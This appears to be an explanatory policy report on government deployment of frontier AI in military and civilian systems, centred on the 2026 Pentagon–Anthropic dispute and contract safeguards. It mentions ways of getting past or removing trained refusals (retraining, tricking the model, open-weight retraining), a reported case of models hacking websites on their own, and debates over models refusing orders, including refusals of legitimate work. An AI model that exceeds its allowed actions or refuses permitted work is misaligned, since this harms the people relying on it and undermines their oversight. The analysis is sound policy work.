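# Government-directed deployment of AI in critical systems, and the case for procurement safeguards

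## How AI models reach government systems, and the two risks this carries

Governments buy AI models from private companies and use them in their armed forces, tax offices, hospitals and welfare agencies. They now buy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. In government-directed deployment, officials choose what the model does, rather than the company that built it. Most of the work is routine, and a mistake usually wastes only a few hours of someone's time. For example, OpenAI expects US military staff to use ChatGPT for summarising policy documents, drafting contract papers and compiling compliance checklists, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*.

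A critical system is a military or civilian system whose failure or misuse can cost people their lives, liberty, income or essential services. Whether a system is critical depends on its use rather than on the AI model it runs, since the same model can draft a checklist or sort intelligence reports for an air campaign.

The US armed forces, for example, prepare target lists in the Maven Smart System, a platform that the government owns and the software company Palantir developed, as Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes how Maven works. The system takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data from more than 150 sources. Image-recognition software then draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around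 friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component proposes an aircraft or launcher and a munition for each target. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

In a hypothetical civilian case, a model compares a benefit claimant's file with payroll and address records and marks the claimant as ineligible, and a caseworker ends the payment. If the model has confused two people with the same name, the claimant loses the rent money and has to appeal. Agencies already use AI for similar work. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 17 AI uses at the Social Security Administration that support service delivery and benefits processing. When an ordinary database gives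 a strange answer, an official can trace the logic line by line. Brookings points out that when an AI system suggests denying a benefit, the reasoning may be hard to explain or even to reproduce, so the claimant and the auditor have less to contest.

### From the developer to the official

The developer sets the earliest limits. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, and it can run filters, which are separate programs (often called classifiers) that scan requests and answers and block some of them. Trained refusals and filters together are model safeguards. They differ from a usage policy, which is the developer's written rules on what customers may do. A customer can break a written rule without any technical skill, but getting past a trained refusal takes the developer's cooperation, a copy of the model to retrain, or a way to trick the model.

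Buyers know this and negotiate over it. Records that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit show that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. By September 2026, officials were describing early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. So a government can influence a model's limits before any soldier or clerk uses it.

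Next, somebody has to run the model on servers, and whoever does so controls the filters, logs and updates. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) describes a cloud-only arrangement in which OpenAI runs its own safety software, keeps its classifiers up to date and does not put models on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI argues that this lets it verify independently that the department respects its red lines. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* lists these as bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. This description of the arrangement is the seller's own, but the logic is sound as far as it goes,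 since a developer that hands over a copy of its model for use on a disconnected machine can no longer monitor or update that copy.

The contract sets what the customer may use the model for. OpenAI's agreement permits "all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety protocols. CNA's *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies* cites a report in The Information that Google accepted similar wording, "any lawful government purpose". Under an any-lawful-use term like these, the government may use the model for any purpose the law permits, even if the developer's usage policy prohibits it. A contract can combine such a term with red lines, as OpenAI says its own does, and its effect then depends heavily on which clause prevails when they conflict. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with seven companies to put their systems on its classified networks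 for "lawful operational use". Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic was not included because it had refused unrestricted use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk.

Many models reach the government through an integrator, a company that builds another firm's model into a system and sells that system to the government. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* describes Palantir as the prime software integrator for Maven, and Reuters found Claude among the tools inside the platform. According to court filings from June 2026, a government version of Grok ran in Maven during the war with Iran. Brookings cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Defense Department also used Claude,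 through its Palantir contract, in the attack on Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro.

When a model arrives this way, the integrator decides which data it receives, which tasks it handles and how its output is displayed. The developer's usage policy binds the final user only if the integrator's contracts pass it on. Civilian agencies also rely on outside firms. Brookings finds that contractors were involved in 72 percent of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which developer details are available.

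The agency then decides whether the software can run on its network, which requires a security approval called an authority to operate. ExecutiveGov reports that these approvals can take up to 18 months and that the Pentagon is looking for ways to speed them up. An agency can also limit who gets accounts and on which networks. Until October 2026, only certain Marine Corps commands could use Maven, and only on SIPRNet, the military's network for secret material. Terrill writes that under the new licence, every command can get accounts on any network it already has permission to use.

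Civilian agencies must also assess and monitor high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety, and must stop using it if it falls short. But each agency decides for itself which AI is high-impact. The Small Business Administration piloted a Palantir tool that could flag pandemic loans as fraudulent, and agency managers told the inspector general that the tool was not high-impact. The inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

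The last person in the chain is the official who acts on the AI's output, such as the officer who approves a strike or the caseworker who ends a payment. In principle, that person can always decline, but how well this check works depends on how much time they have. According to Tom's Hardware, the head of the agency that oversaw Maven at the time said it could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and one Army corps reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people. If 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get a little over a minute. The two figures come from separate claims, one about peak output and the other about staffing, so real reviews may well take longer. Still, they help explain why requiring a human to approve every target is less of a safeguard than it seems.

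A legislature can regulate any of these steps by statute, as France did in 2016 with its Digital Republic Act. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, the act requires French authorities that automate an administrative decision to tell the person affected, offer an appeal to a human reviewer and open the algorithm to public records requests. American limits rely more on rules the executive branch wrote for itself. For instance, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is a departmental directive, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

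### An unreliable system and a harmful order

Two different things can go wrong at the end of this chain, and arguments about government AI often run them together.

One risk is that a government deploys a model that nobody has shown to be reliable or aligned. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably pursues what its developers and legitimate users intend, including in situations its tests didn't cover. Even when officials mean well and give sensible instructions, such a model can produce wrong output or do something nobody asked for.

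The other risk is that an official gives a harmful order and the system carries it out exactly. The official might use it to track a journalist, strike an unlawful target or cut off payments to people entitled to them.

Testing helps a great deal with an unreliable system. The US tax service, the IRS, uses AI to help select which cases its staff take up. Its inspector general examined five such uses, all high-impact and already deployed, and found documented tests of data quality for only one, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. IRS teams told the inspectors that they had checked the data and found it fit for use, so the missing records do not prove that the data went untested. All five uses, though, draw on a data warehouse whose web page carries a warning not to rely on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions. The agency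 could test for that problem by running the model on past returns that auditors have already examined by hand and comparing its selections with what the auditors found. An outdated field in the warehouse would show up as a cluster of wrong selections, which the agency could trace to the source, correct and test again. Testing has limits here too, because alignment partly concerns situations that no tester thought of, but each round removes some errors.

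An AI tool can do harm even when it works as its owner intends. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the Administration for Children and Families, part of the US health department, uses two AI tools to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with President Trump's executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Whether that is harmful is a political dispute. Supporters see an agency carrying out an elected president's instructions, while a charity that loses its grant may see it as harmful. A test could measure how many of the conflicting grants a tool finds and how many it flags by mistake. But even if the tool made no errors, every objection to the orders would still stand, and the agency could carry them out faster and more completely. If a minister told the benefits agency to cut off everyone who had attended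 a protest, a more accurate model would do more damage because it would miss fewer of them.

The two risks conflict when a model is trained to refuse some requests. An officer in the middle of an operation will see a model that refuses a legitimate request as unreliable, and can reasonably want "minimal refusal rates." But a refusal may also be the last obstacle to a harmful order once everyone in the chain of command has agreed to it. Testers can count refusals but cannot settle which ones the country should want, because that depends on who may give the order and for what purpose. The remedies therefore lie mostly outside the laboratory: limits on what the model may be used for, logs, appeals, and outsiders with the power to inspect.

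### The present scale

The widest deployment is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial AI models, which opened in December 2025 and offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. The same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The two officials' figures conflict unless they were counting different things, perhaps people and log-ins, and the lower figure is the safer one. The portal began with unclassified work,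 but Mazol said the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

Maven has fewer users, but much more is at stake. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The growth coincided with the war against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. His figure does not show how often commanders changed or rejected the software's proposals. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September, a status that brings stable long-term funding.

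The best measure of civilian use is an annual inventory that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, compiles from agency reports. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 AI uses, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the high-impact uses. Estimates of the total's growth differ. GovExec finds a rise of 105 percent from a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings finds 69 percent, and its percentages imply a 2024 total of about 2,130. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that this was because the agency had changed its reporting rather than its activities.

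The inventory is also a poor guide to exposure. Nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status are pilots or have not started, and a single entry can be a trivial script or a system that affects millions of people. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does not require agencies to list off-the-shelf commercial products individually unless the use is high-impact. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not report, so the inventory omits Maven and GenAI.mil. Brookings finds that more than 85 percent of the deployed uses that agencies call high-impact lack some of the required information on how the agency manages the risk.

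Growth in agencies' use of AI may slow because many have been using it on trial terms and introductory discounts. The chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, expects use to drop off over eight to ten months as those deals expire, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*.

People who accept all of these facts still disagree about who should set the limits. Some would leave this to the government, because it answers to voters and courts and cannot let a supplier veto its lawful decisions. Others want developers to set the limits, because developers know best where their models fail and can build limits into the product. A third group wants legislatures to write public rules that bind both ministries and companies, so that neither decides alone.

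## The case for letting the government decide how it uses AI

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, and Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research and AI work, made their fullest argument for government control during their dispute with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must accept a term allowing any lawful use before Claude could join GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. Any government that buys AI from a private company could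 make the same arguments as he and Michael did, and those arguments don't depend on whether the designation was legal.

### Accountability to voters

Michael made the democratic argument to reporters in February 2026. Congress passes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and the Pentagon complies, so it is "not democratic" for one company to add its own policies on top, he said (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Decisions about force and surveillance affect everyone, so they should rest with people whom voters can remove. Voters don't elect a company's board, which can rewrite a usage policy without a hearing. A policy that bans a lawful military use takes one of those decisions away from elected officials, so the government should set the limits.

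Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a court brief supporting the government. Its chief legal officer similarly wrote that control of national defence cannot rest with a "private permission structure" (O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*).

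The argument also applies to limits that supporters of Anthropic's two limits would dislike. Suppose voters elect a government that has promised to defend an ally, and a supplier then forbids the use of its model in that defence. Few would call this a safeguard. Even if this supplier picked a bad limit and Anthropic picked good ones, somebody has to judge which limits are bad, and in a democracy that is the job of elected representatives.

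A supplier that declines a use leaves the government free to pursue it with another product, so the democratic argument is weak where it claims that a usage policy takes the decision away from the government. Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another product. The democratic argument therefore supports ending the contract, but it justifies forcing a supplier to sell without limits only if no other supplier will do. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force such a sale.

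Software companies have also long sold their products under licence terms. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) published a letter objecting that the Pentagon had told its AI contractors to replace their standard terms with permission for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, including both bans, when it cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and when it awarded an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

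Michael answers that these terms were not ordinary. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found 25 pages of prohibitions, including one on planning strikes with missiles or bombs, and that such a contract would suit an insurance company. He has a point, since a licence that caps the number of users doesn't restrict which operations an officer can plan. By the end of the talks, though, the two sides were arguing over only two uses.

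"The government" in this argument also mostly means the executive branch. Hegseth introduced the any-lawful-use term in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, and Congress never voted on it. Senior senators on the Armed Services Committee wrote to the Pentagon urging it to settle, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’*. An argument that elected people should decide supports limits written by a legislature at least as well as it supports Hegseth's discretion.

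### Laws already in force

Michael also holds that existing laws and regulations are sufficient. Congress has passed what he calls a "robust set of laws" on surveillance, the Pentagon has its own regulations on autonomous weapons, and it obeys both. If so, a supplier's ban is redundant where it matches the law and an intrusion where it goes further. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, added that the department had "no interest" in using AI for either purpose Anthropic wanted to exclude.

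A ban that repeats the law can still be useful if nobody outside the department is in a position to enforce that law. Under an any-lawful-use term, the executive's lawyers decide first whether a use is lawful. For a classified programme, their decision will often be final, because a court can rule only if someone who was harmed finds out and sues. Lawyers can disagree about the legality of even the most prominent operations. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI* notes that some experts questioned the legality of the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, in which the Pentagon reportedly used Claude.

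The dispute with Anthropic has had mixed results in court, but it shows that the executive's first opinion of its own powers can fail there. Hegseth treated the designation as lawful. Six months after he announced it, the district court held that it broke the governing statute, punished the company for its speech and denied it due process. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different statute, as Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Anthropic could challenge the orders in court because the president and the defense secretary had announced them on social media, whereas a person whose records an analyst has searched in secret gets no such notice.

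Legislators also write laws based on what is practical at the time. Amodei argues that AI can now combine location records, browsing history and social contacts into a profile of any American, according to Fortune (2026). Each record may be harmless and legal to buy. Profiling a whole population this way would once have required an impossible number of analysts, so Congress had little reason to decide whether to allow it.

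Michael told Pirate Wires that the Pentagon should be able to buy databases and scrape the internet because AI companies do so themselves. One objection is that the government, unlike an AI company, can arrest people or put them on a watch list. His argument that Congress and the president should make new policy is stronger. Amodei himself defends company limits partly as a stopgap, because the law has not caught up with the technology and, for now, developers are the ones who see it up close.

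### Reliable supply

The argument from reliable supply appeals to military planners in particular, and it doesn't depend on a theory of democracy. Commanders plan operations around certain tools, and people may die if one of them stops working partway through. A supplier that reserves control over lawful uses might restrict or withdraw its tool, so commanders can't depend on it. The supplier must therefore give up that control or stop supplying the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the ability to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk, even without any intent to sabotage.

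Withdrawing Claude in early 2026 would have hurt the military. Claude was the only AI model used in the military's most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), and Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that removing it could take months.

Michael says two episodes alarmed him. He recalls that when he described a hypersonic missile attack that would leave 90 seconds to respond, Anthropic's negotiators told him he could call them whenever he needed an exception. Then, after the Maduro raid, an Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir how the military had used Claude. Michael took this to mean that the company might pull its software or add a guardrail during an operation. Anthropic has called both accounts false. The district court found no record of what worried the executive, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon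 before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

The court also examined whether Anthropic could have carried out such a threat. In the memo that justified the designation, Michael had written that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot open, alter or shut down an installed copy of Claude, or read the prompts that soldiers type. Nor can it patch the copy. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The two bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

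Some of the worry remains, because a developer can train refusals into a model before delivery, and the appeals court gave weight to that possibility. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. Tests before installation will catch some of these refusals but not all. A supplier can also decline to deliver its next model, which leaves the armed forces with an ageing one.

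But if technical control is the danger, OpenAI should worry the Pentagon more than Anthropic did. By its own account, OpenAI still runs and filters the models it supplies, whereas the monitor on the government version of Claude could only record risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. However, OpenAI had accepted a term allowing any lawful use. The Pentagon's choice of OpenAI suggests that it cared at least as much about who had the formal right to set limits as about who could physically interrupt a mission.

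### Replaceable models

Wei and Shu (2026) turn the worry about supply into a general theory in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep control of six things: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks are divided among models, which version runs, when the system refuses or escalates a request, what gets logged, and who approves the final action.

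A supplier can erode this control without giving an order. It can write restrictions into the model or the contract, change the model's behaviour through an update, or bargain by threatening to leave. It may also be the only party that knows why the model refused a request. Wei and Shu add a slower effect, in which officers get used to one dominant model and come to expect only what it offers. Ordinary commercial habits are enough to produce all of these effects. Keeping a human in the loop does not help much, because an officer may approve every strike and still see only the options that the supplier's model will produce.

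Wei and Shu's remedy is to treat commercial models as replaceable parts of a system that the state owns. If a headquarters wants to know whether a bridge is in military use, for example, the system labels each satellite image with its source and sends the images to one or more commercial models, which return their analysis in a common format. Software under state control checks the confidence of each answer and switches to a backup model if one is unavailable. The system then screens the result against the state's own rules, and a designated official must authorise any action. Logs record the model version, the prompts and every human intervention. The common format lets engineers replace one model without rebuilding the rest of the system. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

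This design answers the supply argument while letting suppliers keep their limits. An army with three interchangeable models can let one developer refuse a task and give the work to another. Wei and Shu share Hegseth's premise about dependence, but their remedy reduces the need for his conclusion.

However, replacing a model is harder than it looks in the diagram. A new model makes different mistakes, so testers have to start over for each use. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. A spare model also doesn't help if every capable supplier refuses the same task. Wei and Shu report no experiment. They outline a proprietary design called the Energetic Paradigm but withhold its inner workings, and Shu's listed affiliation is an institute of the same name.

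A deeper limitation is that the design doesn't protect citizens from the government, because the state owns every layer of control, including those that protect it from suppliers. An official who wants to track protesters can rewrite the screening rules, and the logs will deter that official only if an independent reviewer reads them.

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) proposes a simpler way to end dependence on vendors. A government can run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. No vendor can then withdraw the model, and the government can retrain it to remove unwanted refusals. But Grogan observes that in early 2026 the leading open reasoning models came mostly from Chinese institutions, which makes them an awkward basis for American command systems.

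### Rivals without limits

Michael's favourite examples involve an enemy that moves faster than people can, such as hundreds of drones attacking a base while its troops sleep, or a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds for a response. On this argument, rivals will put AI to every military use that helps them, and a country that lets its suppliers limit its use of AI will be slower in a fight. Losing a war would do more harm than the misuse those limits prevent, so the country shouldn't accept them.

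The examples are weak evidence against Anthropic, because by Michael's account its negotiators were open to exceptions for both. His stronger complaint is that he cannot foresee every exception a department of three million people will need. Contract drafters could partly address this with a standing exception for a whole category, such as defence against incoming missiles and drones, so that nobody has to call the supplier during an attack. Neither example shows what limits China or any other rival places on its own military AI.

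Rivalry can also be a reason to keep a supplier that insists on limits. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October 2026 that the designation could cut off US access to advanced AI while the country competes with China. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic also accepts that there is a race, and says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

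A model that mistakes a decoy for a warhead will do so whatever a rival has deployed, so a rival's haste does not make a weapon more reliable.

### The arms-maker comparison

Michael said that "you can't have an AI company sell AI to the Department of War" and then stop it from doing "Department of War things". The idea is that a company that sells a missile has no say over where it lands. That is true of targets, but the maker does state the missile's range, the temperatures at which it works and how far away friendly troops must stand. Those figures restrict what a commander can sensibly do, but people don't regard them as a veto because they describe the product.

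Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is largely a statement about what its models cannot yet do reliably. Amodei told Michael in January 2026 that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Its usage policy rules out applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026) report in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* that nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, told the court that even the best current systems could not reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting.

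The limit on surveillance fits the comparison only in part. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which would be a defect in the product. It also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, which is a judgement about what the state should be allowed to do. One way to separate the two is to ask whether a limit would still be needed if the model worked perfectly. A perfect model would remove the reliability objection to autonomous weapons, but it would make mass surveillance more thorough. In limiting surveillance, Anthropic is therefore doing something closer to a legislator's work, and the democratic argument keeps most of its force.

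Another difference favours the Pentagon. An army may fire a gun beyond its rated range and accept the consequences, whereas Anthropic's contract prohibited the two uses outright. But an army buys a missile for a stated purpose and tests it for that purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and an any-lawful-use term permits many uses that nobody has tried. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that the technology "fails in unpredictable ways", and that a supplier could reasonably ask what the military was trying to do and how to help it do that safely. The Pentagon could apply its weapons practice to AI by requiring the developer to state where the model fails, running its own trials for each critical use, and making a named official answer for any decision to exceed the stated limits.

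## The case for limits set by AI developers

People who want developers to set the limits start from the point that a company that can state where its model fails can also decline to sell it for work the model would do badly. They add that a developer can build a limit into the product and adopt it long before a legislature acts. Some also see a model that refuses certain orders as a safeguard against the government itself.

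### Knowledge, control and speed

Developers find many of a model's faults before any customer does, because they train it, try to trick it into misbehaving and see how it handles requests from commercial users. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons rests on this kind of knowledge. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to help make the models more reliable. The developer can lift a limit of this kind once the models pass the right tests.

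The Pentagon has also paid for this knowledge. The Intercept reported that its 2025 prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI required the companies to forecast risks and run exercises on future threats, on the grounds that frontier labs could help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called that claim dubious.

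*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) cites Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped The Intercept sue for the Pentagon's AI contracts. Dong pointed out that the technology now informing military decisions had been hacking websites on its own in the summer of 2026. Developers who did not foresee that are unlikely to foresee every failure inside a command system they have never seen. They still know more about the model than the buyer does, but the buyer knows more about the data, the operation and the people who will read the output. Developers' expertise is therefore most useful for setting limits based on what the model can do, and much less useful for deciding which operations are wise.

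Developers can also stop a misuse before it happens, whereas a court can act only afterwards. If an analyst uploads a city's phone-location records and asks for a profile of everyone who attended a march, a filter can block the request. But the filter can check only the request and the files, and an officer with a warrant might submit the same ones as an officer with a grudge. A developer that blocks both will obstruct lawful work.

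OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon shows how quickly a company can tighten its limits on government use. The version published on 28 February 2026 restricted the monitoring of Americans' "private information". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that wording would have left out location, browsing and financial records that the government buys from data brokers. Two days after publishing that version, OpenAI announced a new clause covering commercially acquired personal information. With this clause, the company and the Pentagon addressed, at least on paper, a gap that Congress has left in the law.

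### Obedience and refusal

The argument about obedience concerns an official who gives an unlawful order, and it would hold even if the models never made a mistake.

Rulers rely on other people to carry out their orders. A president who wanted to track every protester, or to stay in power after losing an election, would need thousands of analysts, clerks and soldiers, and some of them would refuse, stall, resign or tell a journalist. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned rather than comply, and his deputy also refused. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals alarmed the country and helped start the impeachment inquiry that preceded Nixon's resignation.

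AI could weaken this check by replacing the people who might refuse. Maven, for instance, reportedly lets about 20 people in one Army corps do the targeting work of 2,000. Suppose one person in a hundred would expose an unlawful order, and each decides independently. Somebody in a team of 2,000 would almost certainly speak up, but the chance that anybody in a team of 20 would is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. The real odds are probably worse, because a leader can pick 20 loyal people far more easily than 2,000. If the system is fully autonomous, the leader needs only the few people who keep it running.

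Amodei comes close to this argument when he writes that autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to show the critical judgement that professional troops do every day. He means judgement in combat, but a soldier's judgement includes knowing when to refuse. Nearly 600 Google employees made a broader point when they warned their chief executive in a letter that AI systems "can centralize power", according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Anthropic's two exclusions fit the argument well, because governments have needed a great many willing people to watch a whole population and to use force against it.

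A model that refuses is a poor substitute for a conscientious soldier, though. An unlawful order to an army depends on many people, who each judge it for themselves. Copies of one model have the same training, so they will tend to all refuse or all comply, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. An official can also lie to the model about having a warrant, and the model may be unable to check. Because the developer chooses which requests the model declines, the power to refuse, which thousands of people once shared, passes to the management of one company.

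A developer could reduce that last problem by training the model to refuse only what is plainly illegal and to refer doubtful cases to a human lawyer, so that the law sets the standard. However, this would do little about legal surveillance, which worries Amodei most. The argument about obedience therefore strongly supports a model that refuses unlawful orders, but gives much weaker support to a company that forbids lawful ones.

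Governments can also press developers to remove refusals. OpenAI says it rejected the Pentagon's proposed clause on "minimal refusal rates" and that the final contract omits it. According to Biddle, a Justice Department lawyer told The Intercept that the document containing the clause was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation within hours. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for the clause and dropped it because the company objected.

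### What the companies agreed with the Pentagon

The companies' stated aims are more alike than their powers to enforce them. OpenAI has published its main clauses. The known terms of Google's classified contract come from a report in The Information, which Engadget and Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* summarise. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's.

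The public knows very little about the other contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July about the agreements of 1 May. She counts eight, because Oracle had joined the seven companies first announced. She complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond the phrase "lawful operational use", and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms.

| Developer | Wording | How the developer can enforce it | Who decides whether there was a breach | Source |
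|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (until the 2026 break) | No mass domestic surveillance; no fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that select and attack targets with no human involved | Contract terms; Anthropic could not monitor or shut down installed copies | No published procedure; in practice the Pentagon, because Anthropic could not read the prompts | Amodei; district court |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes"; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control; no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | Cloud-only access, filters that OpenAI runs, cleared staff, right to terminate | OpenAI says it can verify compliance itself; no published procedure for disputes | OpenAI |
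| Google | "Any lawful government purpose"; the technology should not serve mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Access through an API, a software connection to the model; Google must adjust its filters when the government asks | The government, since Google has no right "to control or veto" its decisions | Engadget; Built In |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Any lawful use; full text unpublished | Nothing published | Nothing published | Fortune; Warren |
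| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | "Lawful operational use"; full text unpublished | Nothing published | Nothing published | Warren |

The district court found that Anthropic's two exclusions existed only in the contract. Fortune had reported in February that Anthropic also enforced them through safeguards inside Claude, but the court's later finding is more reliable for the version the government used.

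Google's limits read more like a statement of shared intentions than a restriction. Google has no right to overrule the Pentagon's decision about what level of human oversight is appropriate. Built In describes the OpenAI and xAI deals as similar to Google's, but OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own filters.

OpenAI's published clauses are also narrower than its announced red lines. Its red line rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The corresponding clause forbids this only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Warren notes that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that its policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon decides what is appropriate, so the clause may permit a weapon that the red line would forbid. The clause on high-stakes decisions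 is likewise limited to decisions that already require a human's approval.

OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. In the published text, the sentence on testing autonomous weapons cites the Pentagon's directive by date (January 2023). The sentence on human control gives no date, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it refers to whatever policy is in force at the time.

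The surveillance clause depends on the user's intention. It prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans and says the system must not be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance. But an agency that watches foreigners also picks up their messages with Americans, which intelligence agencies call incidental collection. If an analyst asks a model to summarise all the messages, the Americans' words go into the summary even though nobody set out to monitor them. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". Warren has asked whether any of the eight agreements allow incidental surveillance.

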